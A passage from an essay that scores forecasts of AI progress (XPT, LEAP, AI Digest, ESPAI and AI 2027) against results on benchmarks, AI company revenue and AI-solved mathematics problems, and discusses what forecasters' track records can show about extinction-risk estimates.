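|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% (Todd, who was above most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 6 (Todd) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
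| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast failed fastest. In LEAP's November and December 2025 survey, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

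The jump was less dramatic than the percentages make it seem. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

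According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and it had doubled by 8 May. Forecasters had expected the doubling to take until about the end of the year. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. Superforecasters were no more cautious than experts on this question, so their worse record on the XPT's AI questions is a poor reason to discount everything they have predicted since.

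Todd is scoring himself as well as others, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He had also argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so finding that most people underestimated the pace of progress supports his view. But LEAP had recorded his forecasts before the results came in. Of the five he scores, three results fell within the range he had given, and in the other two cases he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. His verdict on company leaders is less firm, because they rarely state a probability or a test for judging their forecasts.

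Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated its use at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for test scores and AI companies' sales, but unsupported for growth and jobs.

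Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages, and later realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

A common way to allow for this is to convert a score $s$ into log-odds, which tend to rise more steadily than the score itself:

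$$\ln \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Epoch AI puts the best FrontierMath score at 2% in late 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and at 40.7% a year later. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.9 to −0.4. Another nine months at that pace would have brought it to about 91%, close to the 94% that AI reached in September 2026.

This method looks successful partly because of hindsight. OpenAI reported 24% for o3 in December 2024, and extending the trend from there gives only 55% by September 2026. Two people who both extended the trend, as the XPT results support doing, could have reached very different forecasts because they started a few weeks apart.

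Some forecasters did expect too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. With data up to July, their preliminary estimate was 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario places a year away takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. They too were grading themselves, and a different way of averaging their predictions gave 75% or 84% instead of 65%.

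Even *AI 2027* underestimated how fast revenue would grow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. An error of a few months on a one-year forecast is small compared with the error in the XPT superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%.

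### People who follow AI closely

Another group's forecasts came very close on several benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead, recruiting them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The forecasters were also unusually worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to something like human extinction.

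Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores below include o3's where available.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
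| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two others, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They missed by 20 points on Cybench, where some had thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny.

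AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely, expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast only 32% by the end of 2026, which was still more than most panelists expected.

Attention to recent news probably explains part of their success. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These forecasters also looked only one year ahead, while the XPT's participants looked about three years ahead, so the two records are not directly comparable.

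Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who gave later dates. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Believing that AI will soon transform the world therefore does not explain the respondents' accuracy. The result suggests that they did well because they knew the current scores and how fast those were changing. This explanation is tentative because nobody asked the same questions of a comparison group that paid less attention to AI, and people who enter a forecasting contest for fun may already be better forecasters.

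Knowing the technology helped much less in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

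Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could choose to give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. The true value fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of those for revenue.

Their other forecasts about the wider world had mixed results. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

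An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a prize tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. But revenue at AI companies has since grown faster than even enthusiasts expected.

### The failed forecasts about mathematics

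Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed by ESPAI gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, Todd reports. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October the company released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. That conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

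Other forecasters did better than the researchers, but few were close to correct. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

LEAP counted a problem as solved if AI substantially helped, while Metaculus requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a mathematician reached with Claude clearly satisfies LEAP's rule but may not satisfy Metaculus's. This difference affects scoring, but it isn't enough to make a forecast of 2054 accurate.

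Todd says he was wrong because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people who know both subjects well seem to have expected the same. A few days after OpenAI's October release, mathematicians described their surprise in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a technique from his papers.

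Sauer's example suggests how experts could have misjudged the difficulty. A mathematician knows a few techniques well and may never think of trying them in a distant field, while a model trained on the whole literature can try many of them on each problem. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that by October 2026, AI could produce a decent new result within an hour with little or no human help. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) says that the present speed and cost of research-level proofs would have seemed implausible a few years ago.

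Surprise is weaker evidence than a forecast, because people who were not surprised have less reason to write to a blog, and nobody had asked these mathematicians to predict a date. The ESPAI forecast, which was wrong by 28 years, is stronger evidence because it came from a large group of published researchers in machine learning, the field that built the systems.

A few people expected the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP panelists who gave AI high odds often cited this remark, while those who gave low odds generally ignored it or dismissed what companies say about themselves. The problem turned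 out to be Navier–Stokes, and a rival company solved it about two months later than Hassabis had suggested.

The panelists who listened to an insider were right in this case, but trusting company leaders would have misled them about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Unlike vaguer promises, Hassabis's remark was about a particular project that his own staff were working on.

### What a good record cannot show

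The XPT results don't support giving more trust to forecasters with good short-run records when they predict the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

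A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and luck hides part of any real correlation. If $r$ is the true correlation and $q$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

$$r\sqrt{q}$$

If the true correlation is 0.3 and a quarter of the variation reflects skill ($q = 0.25$), the expected measured correlation is 0.15, which would be hard to tell from chance with 169 people. More resolved questions would raise $q$ and make a real correlation easier to detect.

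Even a perfect measure of skill at forecasting benchmarks would not settle the main dispute about catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on how capable it becomes and on what happens then, and benchmark results are evidence only about the first. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned participants together, the two sides gave almost identical odds that AI would surpass people at most valuable cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, which no benchmark has tested.

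The median sceptic in that project gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%. AI has now done it, so by the reasoning applied to the Olympiad, the evidence favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. But a better forecast of one mathematical breakthrough doesn't settle the whole argument, and it doesn't show that the sceptics are right about extinction.

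In the XPT, experts forecast progress on AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did. This is a reason to give more weight to experts' views on how fast AI will improve, but it, too, provides little evidence about whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several concern effects that benchmarks don't measure, including the share of people in the labour force and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. Another is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if Bostrom says yes, but the superforecasters by only $0.99 / 0.91$, or about 1.09 to 1, if he says no, because both groups expected that answer.
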